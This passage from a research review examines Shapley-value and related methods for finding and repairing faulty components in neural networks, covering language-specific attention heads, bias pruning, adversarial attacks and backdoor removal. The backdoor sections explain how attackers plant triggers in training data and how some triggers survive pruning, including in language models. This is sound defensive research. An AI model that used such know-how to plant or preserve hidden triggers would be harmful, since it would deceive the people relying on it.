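Nobody appears to have repeated the Held and Yang experiment on XLM-R or a newer model. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) uses their method of estimating Shapley values, but to study which heads handle English grammar.

Earlier studies tested heads across languages with other measures. In *Contributions of Transformer Attention Heads in Multi- and Cross-lingual Tasks*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) examined XLM-R and multilingual BERT on three tasks, with nine languages per task. According to Held and Yang, Ma, Zhang and colleagues ranked heads by gradients and fine-tuned the model again as they pruned, so their results cannot separate the effect of removing heads from the effect of retraining.

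Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing on Language*, provide the best recent support for the idea that heads serving one language can disturb another. They scored each head in three language models of 3 to 8 billion weights, using a gradient measure that counts only the examples on which strengthening the head would reduce the loss. The score identifies heads that help with a language, but it is never negative, so it cannot directly identify harmful ones.

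Switching off the 2% of heads with the highest scores for a language, excluding those important to every language, usually hurt performance in that language most. In Aya-23-8B, a model built for 23 languages, this raised perplexity on Chinese from 8.66 to 14.1, while switching off the same number of random heads raised it to 8.94. About 1% of Aya's heads were important for all the languages tested. Switching these off made its summaries much worse in every language except Hindi, where they got slightly worse.

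Liu and colleagues then used the English heads to repair a fault. Mistral-7B often answers in English when asked to summarise an article in another language. Switching off 5% of the English heads for Spanish and Vietnamese, and 1% for Hindi, Japanese and Thai, made it use the right language every time in a test of 100 articles per language:

| | Spanish | Vietnamese | Hindi | Japanese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
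| Right language, complete model | 67% | 35% | 74% | 99% | 78% |
| Right language, English heads off | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Summary quality, complete model | 57.4 | 50.2 | 70.2 | 81.5 | 59.0 |
| Summary quality, English heads off | 71.7 | 80.3 | 85.6 | 81.5 | 69.1 |

This is closer to interference in the ordinary sense than anything in the XLM-R experiments, because one language displaces another. Quality probably improved mostly because the model used the right language, since quality stayed the same in Japanese, where the model already did so. Liu and colleagues do not report how removing random heads instead affects the language of the summaries, and the Chinese tagging result shows why that control matters.

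*Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) also found that deleting random heads can help. Switching off 50 random heads in Llama 3.1 8B raised its score on a question-answering test from 35.3 to 36.5 in English and from 31.1 to 33.3 in German, but lowered it from 28.7 to 20.8 in Chinese. On school mathematics problems, random deletion lowered the English score by 6 points and the Swahili score by 34. Because one language can lose far more than another from deletions that target neither, a difference between languages is poor evidence that the deleted heads were specific to one of them.

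*Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (Naufil, 2026) comes closest to a follow-up. It switched off heads in the upper layers of Aya-23-8B one at a time and tested the model on 500 matching questions in English and Hindi. Switching off some heads affected only English, some only Hindi and some both. It helped on one English question, where the complete model answered that Canada had refused to agree to the League of Nations in 1923. With any one of five heads off, the model gave the correct answer, the Treaty of Lausanne.

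Naufil's categories are less reliable than they sound. Naufil lists only 12 of the tested heads as having no effect on either language, which suggests that a change in one or two answers was enough to classify a head as specific to one language. The experiment also removed heads one at a time, so it doesn't show whether removing all the Hindi heads together would improve performance in English. Naufil cites earlier work on translation models, which found that the most important heads were largely the same across language pairs.

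Research suggests that neurons vary in how specific they are to a language. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) describes neurons that move a model's internal signals between a language-specific region and a shared one. Some of these neurons are specific to one language, while others serve a whole language family. However, *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) cites evidence that similar languages may share few neurons in the model BLOOM, and examines whether shared neurons can help a model transfer what it has learned between languages.

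Finding a language's neurons has also proved easier than improving a model's performance in that language by changing them. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo on English examples, as Held and Yang had done with XLM-R, and tested them in other languages. They then set the test language's neurons to zero or to a typical value. On XNLI, zeroing them in Llama 3.1 lowered accuracy by 0.6 points in Hindi, 0.7 in Vietnamese and 1.5 in Urdu. No setting gave consistent gains. The experiment did not switch off the neurons of competing languages, which should help if the noise explanation is right. The results are therefore stronger evidence against easy repairs than against that explanation.

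Mondal and colleagues also found that two methods of identifying a language's neurons produced largely different sets. The complete Llama model answered 56% of Chinese questions exactly right. Fixing the Chinese neurons at their average output raised this to 61% with one method and lowered it to 10% with the other. The researchers suggest that these neurons also have other functions that the task depends on, so a component that one test identifies as specific to a language can still be necessary for much else.

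## Can removing a few filters or heads reduce bias or weakness to attack?

Removing a few filters can greatly reduce a specific fault in an image classifier. Ghorbani and Zou showed this in 2020 on a biased gender classifier and on a network under attack. Similar deletions in language models have worked less reliably and often make the model somewhat worse at language. Most of the methods used to choose those deletions don't use Shapley values.

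### A classifier that failed on Black women

Ghorbani and Zou trained their gender classifier, a SqueezeNet with 2,976 filters, on photographs of celebrities. It classified 98.0% of the test photographs correctly. They then tried it on PPB, the balanced set of photographs of Black women, white women, Black men and white men. For Black women, the classifier was only slightly more accurate than random guessing.

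They estimated Shapley values for accuracy on half of the PPB images and switched off the most negative filters. The other half of the images served as the test:

| Accuracy on PPB | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 54.7% | 81.9% |
| All four groups | 84.9% | 91.7% |
| The other three groups together | 95.0% | 95.0% |

If each group counts for a quarter of the overall figure, the last row follows from the first two, and the improvement for Black women accounts for the entire overall gain. Ghorbani and Zou also report a substantial improvement for white women, so under the same assumption, accuracy on men must have fallen enough to offset that improvement.

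Lowering the classifier's threshold for predicting "woman" would produce a similar pattern, with more women and fewer men classified correctly. Ghorbani and Zou do not report trying this simpler repair, which would have shown whether deleting filters did anything more. Deleting filters also slightly reduced accuracy on the original celebrity photographs.

### Average accuracy and the gap between groups

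The score in this experiment was average accuracy over a balanced set of faces, not the gap in accuracy between groups. Because Shapley values are linear, a filter's value was the mean of its values for the four groups. A filter could therefore lower accuracy for Black women and still have a positive value if it raised accuracy enough for the other groups.

Suppose the score were instead the accuracy for Black women minus the average accuracy for the other three groups. This score is negative while Black women are worse off, and it rises as the gap closes. Three imaginary filters show how the choice matters, with values in percentage points:

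| Filter | Value for Black women | Value for each other group | Value for average accuracy | Value for the gap score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | −4 | +2 | +0.5 | −6 |
| K | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| L | 0 | +3 | +2.25 | −3 |

Deleting components by average accuracy would remove only K, which harms everyone equally. Deleting them by the gap score would remove J, which is at least plausible, but also L, which does not harm Black women. Removing L would probably narrow the gap only by making the classifier worse for everyone else.

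A score based only on a gap can rate a broken network above a working one. With every filter off, the classifier gives the same answer for every face, so the gap between Black and white women is zero. If the score is minus that gap, efficiency requires the filters' Shapley values to add up to minus the complete network's gap, so the filters are rated harmful on balance.

Average accuracy minus half the gap would be a safer score, because it also counts the accuracy lost by removing useful filters. If researchers recorded each coalition's accuracy separately for the four groups, they could calculate Shapley values for any score that combines those accuracies without running the network again.

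### Sixteen filters and a standard attack

The second experiment used Inception-v3. For each image, the attacker chose a wrong class at random and used projected gradient descent, which changed the pixels in 30 steps, each in the direction that most increased the network's score for that class. The attack could change each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels.

The score was the attacker's success rate minus ordinary accuracy, so the filters with high Shapley values were the ones to remove. These values had a rank correlation of only 0.3 with the Shapley values for ordinary accuracy, which suggests that the network uses its filters differently on altered images than on ordinary ones.

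After Ghorbani and Zou removed the top 16 filters, the attack's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 0.1%. The network also classified many of the altered images correctly, rather than just giving a different wrong answer. But accuracy on unaltered images fell from 74% to 67%. Removing 20 random filters leaves that accuracy unchanged, so some of the 16 also helped the network classify unaltered images.

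The 0.1% applies only to attacks on the original network. Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that an attacker who knows which filters are gone can design a new attack against the edited network, and that deletion is then not an effective defence. They also tried images that attackers had designed against other architectures. The success rate of these attacks fell by 37% on average, though they do not say whether this is relative or in percentage points. Deletion may therefore offer some protection against attackers who cannot examine the network.

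### Conductance as a rival

Ghorbani and Zou compared both repairs with neuron conductance, the leading gradient-based measure of a neuron's importance at the time. It belongs to a family of methods called integrated gradients. The calculation starts from a baseline, such as a black image, and turns it gradually into the real image. At each step, it multiplies the change in a filter's output by the network's sensitivity to that output, then adds up the products:

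$$\text{conductance}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_j} \cdot \frac{d z_j}{d\alpha} \, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the network's output, $z_j$ is the output of filter $j$, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way from the baseline to the real image. Ghorbani and Zou approximated the integral with 50 steps. Conductance is computed only on the complete network, so it does not measure what a filter does when other filters are missing.

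| | Shapley | Conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Gender classifier: accuracy on PPB (84.9% before) | 91.7% | 88.7% |
| Gender classifier: filters removed | "many fewer" | 105 |
| Attack: filters removed for the same fall in success | 16 | 20 |
| Attack: accuracy on unaltered images (74% before) | 67% | 53.2% |

Conductance also found harmful filters, but removing them did more damage than removing those chosen by Shapley value. The Shapley ranking may do better partly because its score function measures accuracy directly, whereas conductance requires an output with a gradient. Ghorbani and Zou did not compare either repair with leave-one-out, so it is unclear how much averaging over coalitions contributed.

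### Removing attention heads for fairness

Most later work on language models chooses heads without Shapley values. One example is fairness-aware structured pruning (FASP), which Zayed and colleagues introduced in 2024. According to *Attention Pruning* (Dasu, Rashid and colleagues, 2025), FASP measures each head's leave-one-out effect on bias and perplexity by switching off that head alone. It protects the heads that matter most for perplexity, usually the top 30%, and removes the remaining heads whose absence reduces bias most.

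Dasu and colleagues searched for sets of heads instead, to allow for interactions between heads. They measured bias and perplexity for tens of thousands of random deletions and trained two small surrogate networks to predict both. A randomised search then tried about 2,940 sets per second on the surrogates, compared with about five per hour on Llama-2-7B itself. Collecting the data and training the surrogates took about 1,900 GPU hours for a model of this kind.

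Both methods use the same measure of bias. The model continues sentences that mention different groups, such as transgender or non-binary people, and a separate classifier rates how toxic each continuation is. If $T_g$ is the average toxicity for group $g$ and $\bar{T}$ is the average over all groups, then

$$\text{bias} = \sum_g \left| \bar{T} - T_g \right|$$

The table gives gender bias for four of the six models tested, with perplexity in brackets. Lower is better for both:

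| Model | Complete | FASP | Attention Pruning | Best random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.402 (43.6) | 0.270 (58.1) | 0.255 (52.1) | 0.292 (56.3) |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 0.399 (35.6) | 0.221 (47.2) | 0.241 (41.9) | 0.168 (54 million) |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.446 (11.7) | 0.288 (13.2) | 0.264 (13.2) | 0.379 (14.6) |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.400 (6.8) | 0.342 (6.8) | 0.316 (7.2) | 0.377 (9.5) |

Searching for sets did better than FASP on both bias and perplexity in four of the six models. On the larger models, both methods reduced bias with a modest increase in perplexity, except that FASP left perplexity unchanged on Llama-2-7B. The results for GPT-2 are less impressive, because the best of several random deletions came close to FASP on both measures.

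GPT-Neo-125M reached its lowest bias after random deletion had left it unable to produce meaningful text. Dasu and colleagues explain that meaningless text has low bias by default, so they also search for low perplexity.

Removing heads to reduce gender bias also reduced the four other measured biases in all six models. In Llama-2-7B, racial bias fell from 0.458 to 0.385 and bias about sexual orientation from 0.612 to 0.490. This may be because the same heads contribute to several biases, but the scores would also fall if the models wrote less toxic text about every group. For example, halving the toxicity for every group would halve the bias score but leave the ratios between groups unchanged. Reporting the toxicity for each group would distinguish these two explanations.

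Dasu and colleagues already have the scores needed for a Shapley ranking. Their random deletions removed at most 10% to 20% of the heads, so a regression on those scores would estimate each head's value in nearly complete networks, much like the truncated average described earlier. The resulting ranking could be compared directly with FASP and the surrogate search without collecting new coalition scores.

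Other methods find biased components from the model's internal signals. *BiasGym* (Islam, Borenstein et al., 2025) measures how strongly each head favours a biased answer over an unbiased one, then sets the biased heads' outputs to zero. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (Lin, Li et al., 2026) locates biased neurons with integrated gradients, from the same family of methods as conductance, and changes their outputs. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (Jahan, 2026) removes only part of a head's output, because a head that responds to gendered pronouns may also help the model track whom they refer to.

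### When fairness means refusing to answer

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*, report much larger effects. They asked models to choose between two groups, for example by asking whether men or women are more trustworthy. A second language model marked each answer as fair if the tested model declined to choose and unfair if it picked a group.

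They then scored each head by how closely its output aligned with the model's internal representation of the answer. The heads to remove were those with high scores on unfair answers but not on fair ones. Deleting them halved the rate of unfair answers in Llama-3.1-8B and cut it by two-thirds in Qwen2.5-7B:

| | Llama, complete | Llama, heads removed | Qwen, complete | Qwen, heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
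| Unfair answers | 57.9% | 28.5% | 31.7% | 10.8% |
| School mathematics | 86.3% | 82.1% | 92.9% | 91.1% |
| General knowledge | 58.8% | 52.1% | 60.4% | 58.2% |

Llama lost more than six points on the knowledge test, though Han and colleagues describe the effect on general ability as minimal. Code generation hardly changed in either model.

Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, repeated the method on the same two models and did not find the improvement. The original description leaves open which internal signal the heads' outputs are compared with, so Alam tried two readings. Each selected ten heads, which Alam removed before testing the models on 80 new questions:

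| Model and reading | Unfair before | Unfair after | Answers impossible to classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, last layer | 76.2% | 77.5% | 0 |
| Qwen, matching layer | 76.2% | 87.3% | 1 |
| Llama, matching layer | 70.8% | 79.5% | 7 |
| Llama, last layer | 70.8% | 58.2% | 25 |

The only apparent success came from a damaged model, and 31% of its answers could not be classified as fair or unfair. The percentages exclude these answers. Counting them as fair would have lowered the final share of unfair answers to 40% and made the deletion look very successful.

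Alam also deleted ten random sets of heads from the same layers. Among the sets that did not produce too much broken text, the rate of unfair answers ranged from 64% to 100% in Qwen and from 60% to 89% in Llama. A single random deletion is therefore a poor baseline, because almost any chosen set could look good or bad compared with it.

To check that the test could detect a real effect, Alam removed the heads that scored highly on fair answers but not on unfair ones. This turned eight of Qwen's fair answers and 13 of Llama's into unfair ones, and no unfair answers became fair. The method may therefore be better at finding heads that help a model decline a question than at finding heads that carry a stereotype.

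Alam's test used 60 questions to choose heads, compared with 2,516 in the original, and its models were compressed to four bits per weight. These differences could explain some of the disagreement, but the successful check makes it less likely that the test was too weak.

Changing the prompt had a far larger effect than removing heads. Alam's questions included an instruction to play a character. On a related set of questions, Qwen's rate of unfair answers fell from 96.7% to 18.0% without that instruction, and to 27.9% with an explicit request to be fair. Anyone who controls the prompt should try changing it before removing parts of the model.

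### A repair for one kind of question

Deletions may also work only in the situation that researchers used to choose them. Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down Bias*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct how much to offer for various products, changing only the seller's name. The model suggested lower prices for names that people associate with Black Americans.

They did not use Shapley values. For neurons, they multiplied activations by weights, and for heads, they measured attention to the name. They removed components that ranked highly for Black-associated names but not for white-associated ones. The table gives the remaining difference in suggested prices, in standard deviations, with zero meaning equal treatment:

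| Prompts used to choose the components | Neurons removed | Heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| None (complete model) | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| The test prompt itself | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| Nine other purchases | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| Nine requests about services, activities and finance | −0.37 | −0.57 |

Removing neurons worked better than removing heads at every stage. Neurons chosen from other purchases removed about two-thirds of the difference, but heads chosen from other kinds of request removed almost none of it. Only 12% to 16% of the neurons chosen for the other kinds of request were also chosen for a purchase.

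Ma, Salinas and colleagues conclude that racial bias is partly specific to its context. That is plausible, but their comparison changes the number of components removed as well as the context. When they used nine prompts, they removed only the components selected for all nine, so they removed fewer. Removing the same number each time would show how much of the decline comes from the change of context.

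At least 98% of the pruned models' answers were still numbers within the original price range, so pruning rarely led to nonsense prices. This check does not cover the models' language or their performance on other tasks.

### Shapley values for the wrong score

Two studies of stereotypes use Shapley values, but they don't score the language model's own behaviour. *Deciphering Stereotypes in Pre-Trained Language Models* (Ma, Scheible and colleagues, 2023) trained a separate classifier, called a probe, to recognise stereotyped sentences from a model's internal signals. It computed Shapley values for the heads that supplied those signals, and reports that removing the highest-ranked heads reduced bias without harming language modelling or other tasks.

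*Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (D'Souza, 2026) extended the approach to GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B, and to single neurons within the most important heads. The probes reached 73% and 80% accuracy. Removing about 5% of the neurons from a probe's input reduced the probe's accuracy to chance, so the ranking found the signals that the probe depended on.

D'Souza then switched off the top neurons in the language models themselves. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which a model finds a stereotyped sentence more likely than its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The language score is the percentage in which it prefers a meaningful sentence to an unrelated one:

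| | Stereotype score, before | After | Language score, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 55.97 | 55.85 | 90.78 | 90.66 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.22 | 57.68 | 91.14 | 90.97 |

The models kept both their command of language and nearly all of their stereotypes. D'Souza suggests that many components carry the same information and that this information can bypass any one layer. A probe given only GPT-2's initial word representations, before any attention head had processed them, was also 73% accurate. Deleting neurons from heads cannot remove information that is already in those representations.

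The choice of score function is an equally good explanation. The Shapley values measured how much each neuron helped the probe recognise a stereotype, but the aim was to change which sentences the language model prefers. A neuron can help the probe a lot without affecting those preferences. Ghorbani and Zou avoided this mismatch by scoring the behaviour they wanted to repair.

D'Souza already reports a measure that could serve as the score:

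$$\text{combined score} = \text{language score} \times \frac{\min(\text{stereotype score},\; 100 - \text{stereotype score})}{50}$$

An unbiased model with perfect language would score 100. A broken model that chose at random would score 50, below the complete Llama model's 75.3, so a broken model would not be mistaken for a repaired one. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, as many as the version of XLM-R for which Held and Yang estimated Shapley values on one graphics processor. It is therefore feasible to estimate how much each head adds to this combined score. Doing so would test Ghorbani and Zou's approach on a language model much more directly than any of these studies.

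## Is it better to delete the components found or to adjust them?

When there is enough data to guide the changes, adjusting a network's weights usually removes a fault more thoroughly than deleting components. But deletion can work with as little as one image per class. The evidence is indirect, because nobody appears to have compared the two methods on the same components chosen by Shapley value.

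Repair can fail at either of its two steps, locating the faulty components or changing them. Deletion allows only one change. Fine-tuning adjusts weights by following gradients on a set of examples. A search tries many small changes to the located components' weights and keeps those that score best. Setting all of a neuron's weights to zero deletes it, so a perfect search could never do worse than deletion on the examples that guide it. But having more possible changes also makes overfitting easier when there are few examples.

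### Planted triggers

Most experiments that compare deleting with adjusting concern backdoors, which are faults that an attacker plants during training. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small coloured square, to some of the training images and labels them all as one target class. The trained network assigns almost any image with the trigger to that class. It still classifies ordinary images normally, so testing it on them doesn't reveal the fault.

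To compute Shapley values for the trigger's success rate, a defender needs images that contain the trigger, which only the attacker knows. Guan, Tu and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation*, reconstruct it. For each class $c$, they look for a pattern $T_c$ and a mask $M_c$, which controls where and how strongly the pattern covers a clean image $a$:

$$a_c = (1 - M_c) \odot a + M_c \odot T_c$$

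Trigger reconstruction looks for the pattern and mask that push images into class $c$ while covering as little of each image as possible. A backdoor is a shortcut to the target class, so that class needs an unusually small mask. The reconstructed triggers appeared in about the right place but differed from the real ones in shape and colour.

### Deleting one neuron in a hundred

Guan and colleagues then estimated each neuron's Shapley value for the trigger's success rate, deleted about 1% of the neurons, starting with the highest values, and fine-tuned the network on the clean images available. They had one image per class, which means ten images for CIFAR-10. These are five of their ten tests:

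| Network and trigger | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Trigger success before | Trigger success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, coloured square | 86.1% | 85.6% | 99.6% | 0.1% |
| Traffic signs, coloured square | 97.0% | 96.9% | 99.6% | 0.5% |
| Traffic signs, coloured square, ResNet-18 | 95.2% | 92.3% | 100% | 0.5% |
| Traffic signs, slight warping of the image | 98.2% | 97.5% | 98.1% | 0.9% |
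| Faces, a pair of glasses | 98.4% | 95.9% | 100% | 0.6% |

Trigger success fell below 1% in all ten tests. Accuracy changed by less than a point in seven of them and fell by one to three points in the others. Knowing the real trigger would have raised the final accuracy on faces with glasses from 95.9% to 97.3%. A network can learn very little from ten images, so deletion probably caused most of the drop in trigger success.

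Fine-Pruning, an older method that deletes neurons with little activity on clean images, had to remove about 25% of the neurons. On CIFAR-10 it left accuracy at 35.4%. With so few images, many healthy neurons also look inactive.

The estimates differ slightly from ordinary Shapley values. Guan and colleagues end each pass once trigger success falls below 20%, much as Ghorbani and Zou end theirs when accuracy falls too low, but they discard the remaining contributions instead of counting them as zero. After 30 passes, they also switch off the neurons with the highest estimates early in each pass, so that these get more samples. The result measures what a neuron contributes while the trigger still works, which is closer to what is needed for choosing which neurons to delete.

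After 50 passes, 46 of Held and Yang's top 50 neurons were among the 70 highest in a reference estimate from 5,000 passes, compared with 27 for the adaptive sampling of Ghorbani and Zou. Stopping at 50 passes puts that method at a disadvantage, however, because with the constants Held and Yang use, one term of the error bound is still 0.2, too large to rule out many neurons. The whole repair took about 21 minutes for the traffic-sign network, and more than half of that was spent reconstructing the trigger.

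Guan and colleagues also repaired networks without real images, using substitutes generated from statistics stored in the network. Accuracy fell more than with real images, so they deleted only neurons that ranked high for trigger success and low for ordinary accuracy. Requiring both prevents a large effect on the attack from outweighing a considerable loss of accuracy, as it can in Ghorbani and Zou's combined score. On CIFAR-10, trigger success fell from 100% to 0.9% and accuracy from 86.5% to 83.0%.

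### Fine-tuning can bring a trigger back

A later defence makes the most direct comparison between deleting and adjusting, though without Shapley values. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, estimate how the trigger shifts the signals entering the network's final layer. They calculate the smallest shift $s$ that would move every clean image into the target class, then use it in three ways:

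- Deletion removes the neurons that the shift affects most.
- Deletion with fine-tuning then trains the remaining network on clean images.
- Targeted fine-tuning deletes nothing. It trains the network to classify clean images correctly both as they are and after adding $s$ to their internal signals.

The table gives average accuracy over six attacks, with trigger success in brackets:

| | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | TinyImageNet (200 classes) |
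|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 93.7% (99.7%) | 94.2% (99.0%) | 62.2% (99.8%) |
| Deletion | 90.7% (46.0%) | 93.9% (35.0%) | 58.4% (16.8%) |
| Deletion with fine-tuning | 93.5% (47.9%) | 94.8% (58.7%) | 58.9% (0.2%) |
| Targeted fine-tuning | 92.2% (2.4%) | 93.9% (2.4%) | 58.9% (0.4%) |

Ordinary fine-tuning restored accuracy but sometimes restored the backdoor too. In one traffic-sign network, deletion had cut the trigger's success rate to 0.3%, and fine-tuning brought it back to 98.8%. Clean images contain no trigger, so training on them doesn't teach the network to ignore it. On TinyImageNet, however, fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor that remained after deletion. Anyone who fine-tunes after a deletion should therefore measure the fault again.

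Targeted fine-tuning changes the whole network, so its success doesn't show that adjusting a few located neurons is enough. Locating them may not be necessary either. Iwahana and colleagues also tested three fine-tuning methods that don't locate faulty neurons. On CIFAR-10, FT-SAM did about as well as their own method, with 92.9% accuracy and 2.0% trigger success. On traffic signs, SAU left trigger success at 0.1%. FST was much less reliable, leaving trigger success at 39.9% on CIFAR-10 and 35.5% on traffic signs.

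All these methods had 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. With 1%, targeted fine-tuning cut the accuracy of a ResNet-18 for traffic signs from 95.1% to 71.0%. Guan and colleagues repaired a ResNet-18 that had also suffered a patch attack, using one image per class, and its accuracy fell by only 2.9 points. The triggers, image sizes and shares of poisoned data differed, but the gap suggests that deletion is better when clean images are very scarce.

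Part of the lost accuracy is unrelated to removing a backdoor. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) applied the same defences to matching networks that had never learned a backdoor. Fine-Pruning lowered the accuracy of such a network by 3.79 points with 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points with all of it. Accuracy losses are therefore not comparable between experiments that used different amounts of clean data.

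### Searching for new weights

Software engineers repair programs by locating suspicious code and then searching for a patch. *Arachne* (2019) applied this approach to a network's weights to correct specific misclassifications, and *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (2022) used estimates of each neuron's causal effect to decide where to search.

*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values for the first step. Its method, SHARPEN, approximates them with Deep SHAP in a single backward pass through the network. The players are the individual outputs of one layer. Switching one off means replacing it with its typical value on a set of background images, and the score is one of the network's final outputs, such as the one for a particular class. Deep SHAP avoids running coalitions by treating each non-linear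 step as a straight line between the background signal and the current one.

For a backdoor, the repair has four steps:

1. Run Deep SHAP on the same triggered image in the attacked network and in a clean version from before the attack.
2. Score each layer by the average absolute difference between the two sets of values, and select the layers with the highest scores.
3. Within those layers, score each neuron $j$ by its own difference, $C_N(j) = |S_{\text{faulty}}(j) - S_{\text{clean}}(j)|$, and select the top $K$. In convolutional layers, trace these outputs back to the filters and weights that produced them.
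4. Search for changes to the selected weights with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method.

CMA-ES draws a batch of random changes, tests each one, and centres the next batch on the best. It also learns which weights should change together. The search minimises a weighted sum of the remaining fault, the loss of ordinary accuracy, the distance between the network's internal signals on faulty and ordinary inputs, and the size of the weight changes. *Neural Network Repair With Shapley-Guided Search* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also locates neurons by Shapley value, but treats repair and performance as separate objectives in the search.

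SHARPEN achieved large reductions in all three kinds of fault. The changes are relative to the starting values, averaged over three triggers for each backdoored network and over five tests for unfairness:

| Fault | Network | Change in fault | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger success | VGG13 | −98.73% | −0.95% |
| Trigger success | ResNet18 | −99.97% | +4.67% |
| Trigger success | VGG16 | −91.9% | −5.3% |
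| Adversarial success | VGG13 | −95.00% | −0.66% |
| Adversarial success | ResNet18 | −99.80% | −0.37% |
| Unfairness | Two small networks for income and credit data | −78.05% | −1.84% |

VGG16 was the hardest to repair. A faint watermark still worked as a trigger on about 13% of images, and removing a patch trigger reduced the network's accuracy by 11.3%. Unfairness here means the difference between the distributions of predictions for two groups, such as men and women. IDNN, a competing method that freezes the outputs of faulty neurons, reduced unfairness by 68.36% and accuracy by 3.97%. That favours adjusting neurons over freezing them, which is close to deletion, but the two methods also choose their neurons differently.

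SHARPEN took 80 seconds on average to repair a backdoor on one graphics processor, including only 4 to 12 seconds to locate the neurons. The fastest rival averaged 486 seconds. SHARPEN's largest average lead over the best rival on backdoors was 10.56 points, on ResNet18, but that figure is unreliable because one of the rival's results implies an accuracy of 104%.

### What the Shapley values contribute

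SHARPEN ranks neurons by how much their influence differs between the clean and attacked networks, not by whether their contribution is negative. Because it uses the absolute difference, a neuron that lost influence in the attack ranks as high as one that gained the same amount. In an example from Sun, Chen and colleagues, a highly ranked channel responded much more weakly in the attacked network than in the clean one. Deleting such a channel could remove whatever useful function it still had, whereas adjusting its weights might restore what it had lost. This kind of ranking therefore suits adjustment better than deletion.

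The need for a clean version is a more serious problem, because someone who has the network from before the attack can use that instead. The ResNet18 networks with backdoors started at 86% to 88% accuracy, and the best reached about 94% after repair. Sun, Chen and colleagues' ResNet18 without a backdoor, which they used for the adversarial tests, was 98.98% accurate. The average gain of 4.67% therefore seems to be a partial recovery of the accuracy lost in the attack.

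Xu and colleagues found a similar effect in BackdoorBench, a standard benchmark. Its settings for three attacks never lower the learning rate (the size of each training step), so those networks start with poor accuracy. Fine-tuning and related defences raised the accuracy of such a network by 1.84 points even when it had no backdoor. With a corrected training schedule, the same defences lowered its accuracy by 0.78 points.

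An independently trained clean network would not solve the problem, because its neurons would not correspond to those in the attacked network. It is also unclear what replaces the clean version in the other two repairs, since a network that is unfair or vulnerable to adversarial images usually has no earlier version without the fault.

Sun, Chen and colleagues did test whether locating the neurons matters, by running the same search on different ones:

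| Change in fault | Random neurons | Lowest-ranked | Highest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch trigger, VGG13 | −0.5% | −0.1% | −99.1% |
| Adversarial images, VGG13 | −0.5% | −0.7% | −95.0% |
| Racial unfairness, income data | −36.4% | −16.7% | −90.8% |

The search achieved almost nothing in the image networks unless the neurons were chosen well, but in the much smaller income network, searching random neurons gave two-fifths of the full improvement. The choice of search method mattered less, at least for fairness, where an alternative called RACOS reduced unfairness by 87.40% but lowered accuracy by 3.02%.

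These tests show that the ranking is much better than chance, but not that it has to use Shapley values. With both versions of the network available, an obvious alternative is to select the neurons whose weights changed most during the attack. Another is to select those whose outputs differ most between the versions. Sun, Chen and colleagues don't test either alternative. They also don't delete the highest-ranked neurons to see whether the search was necessary, although this would take very little time because repair worked best with 20 selected neurons.

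A successful repair doesn't prove that the fault was only in the components that were changed. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reduced language models' word-for-word repetition of memorised text by 44% to 94% by deleting attention heads. Different criteria selected different heads, yet every criterion worked, which suggests that the memorised text is spread across many heads.

### Attackers who adapt

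Repairing a few neurons works only if the fault is concentrated in them, and an attacker can try to prevent that. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) describes a trigger that survived Fine-Pruning until nearly all 512 filters in a layer had been removed, by which point accuracy on ordinary inputs had also collapsed. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, in networks that find objects in photographs, pruning weakened triggers only by ruining the detector. Neither paper tested a Shapley ranking, which might find the relevant filters sooner.

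Language models have been difficult to repair as well. In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025), a trigger based on sentence structure still changed 31.7% of a model's answers about the tone of film reviews after gradient-based pruning, and 41.7% after fine-tuning alone.

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested SHARPEN only against fairly weak attacks. The three kinds of trigger they used, a patch, a watermark and a warping of the image, all predate SHARPEN. For the adversarial tests, they used the fast gradient sign method, which alters an image in a single step, whereas Ghorbani and Zou used 30 steps. They collected images that fooled the original network, used some for the repair and tested the repaired network on the rest, but they did not test new attacks on it. The reductions of 95.00% and 99.80% therefore apply only to attacks on the original network, as does the 0.1% that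 Ghorbani and Zou reported.

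## Do the rankings hold across data, repeated estimates and training runs?

Shapley rankings of components change little when researchers repeat the estimate on the same network with the same examples. They are much less certain to hold for new examples or tasks, and studies of related measures suggest that training the network again can change them considerably.

An estimated value can change for four reasons: the random orders, the attribution set (the examples used to compute the values), the task and the training run. The orders and the examples cause errors in the estimate:

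$$\hat{\varphi}_i = \varphi_i + e_{\text{orders}} + e_{\text{examples}}$$

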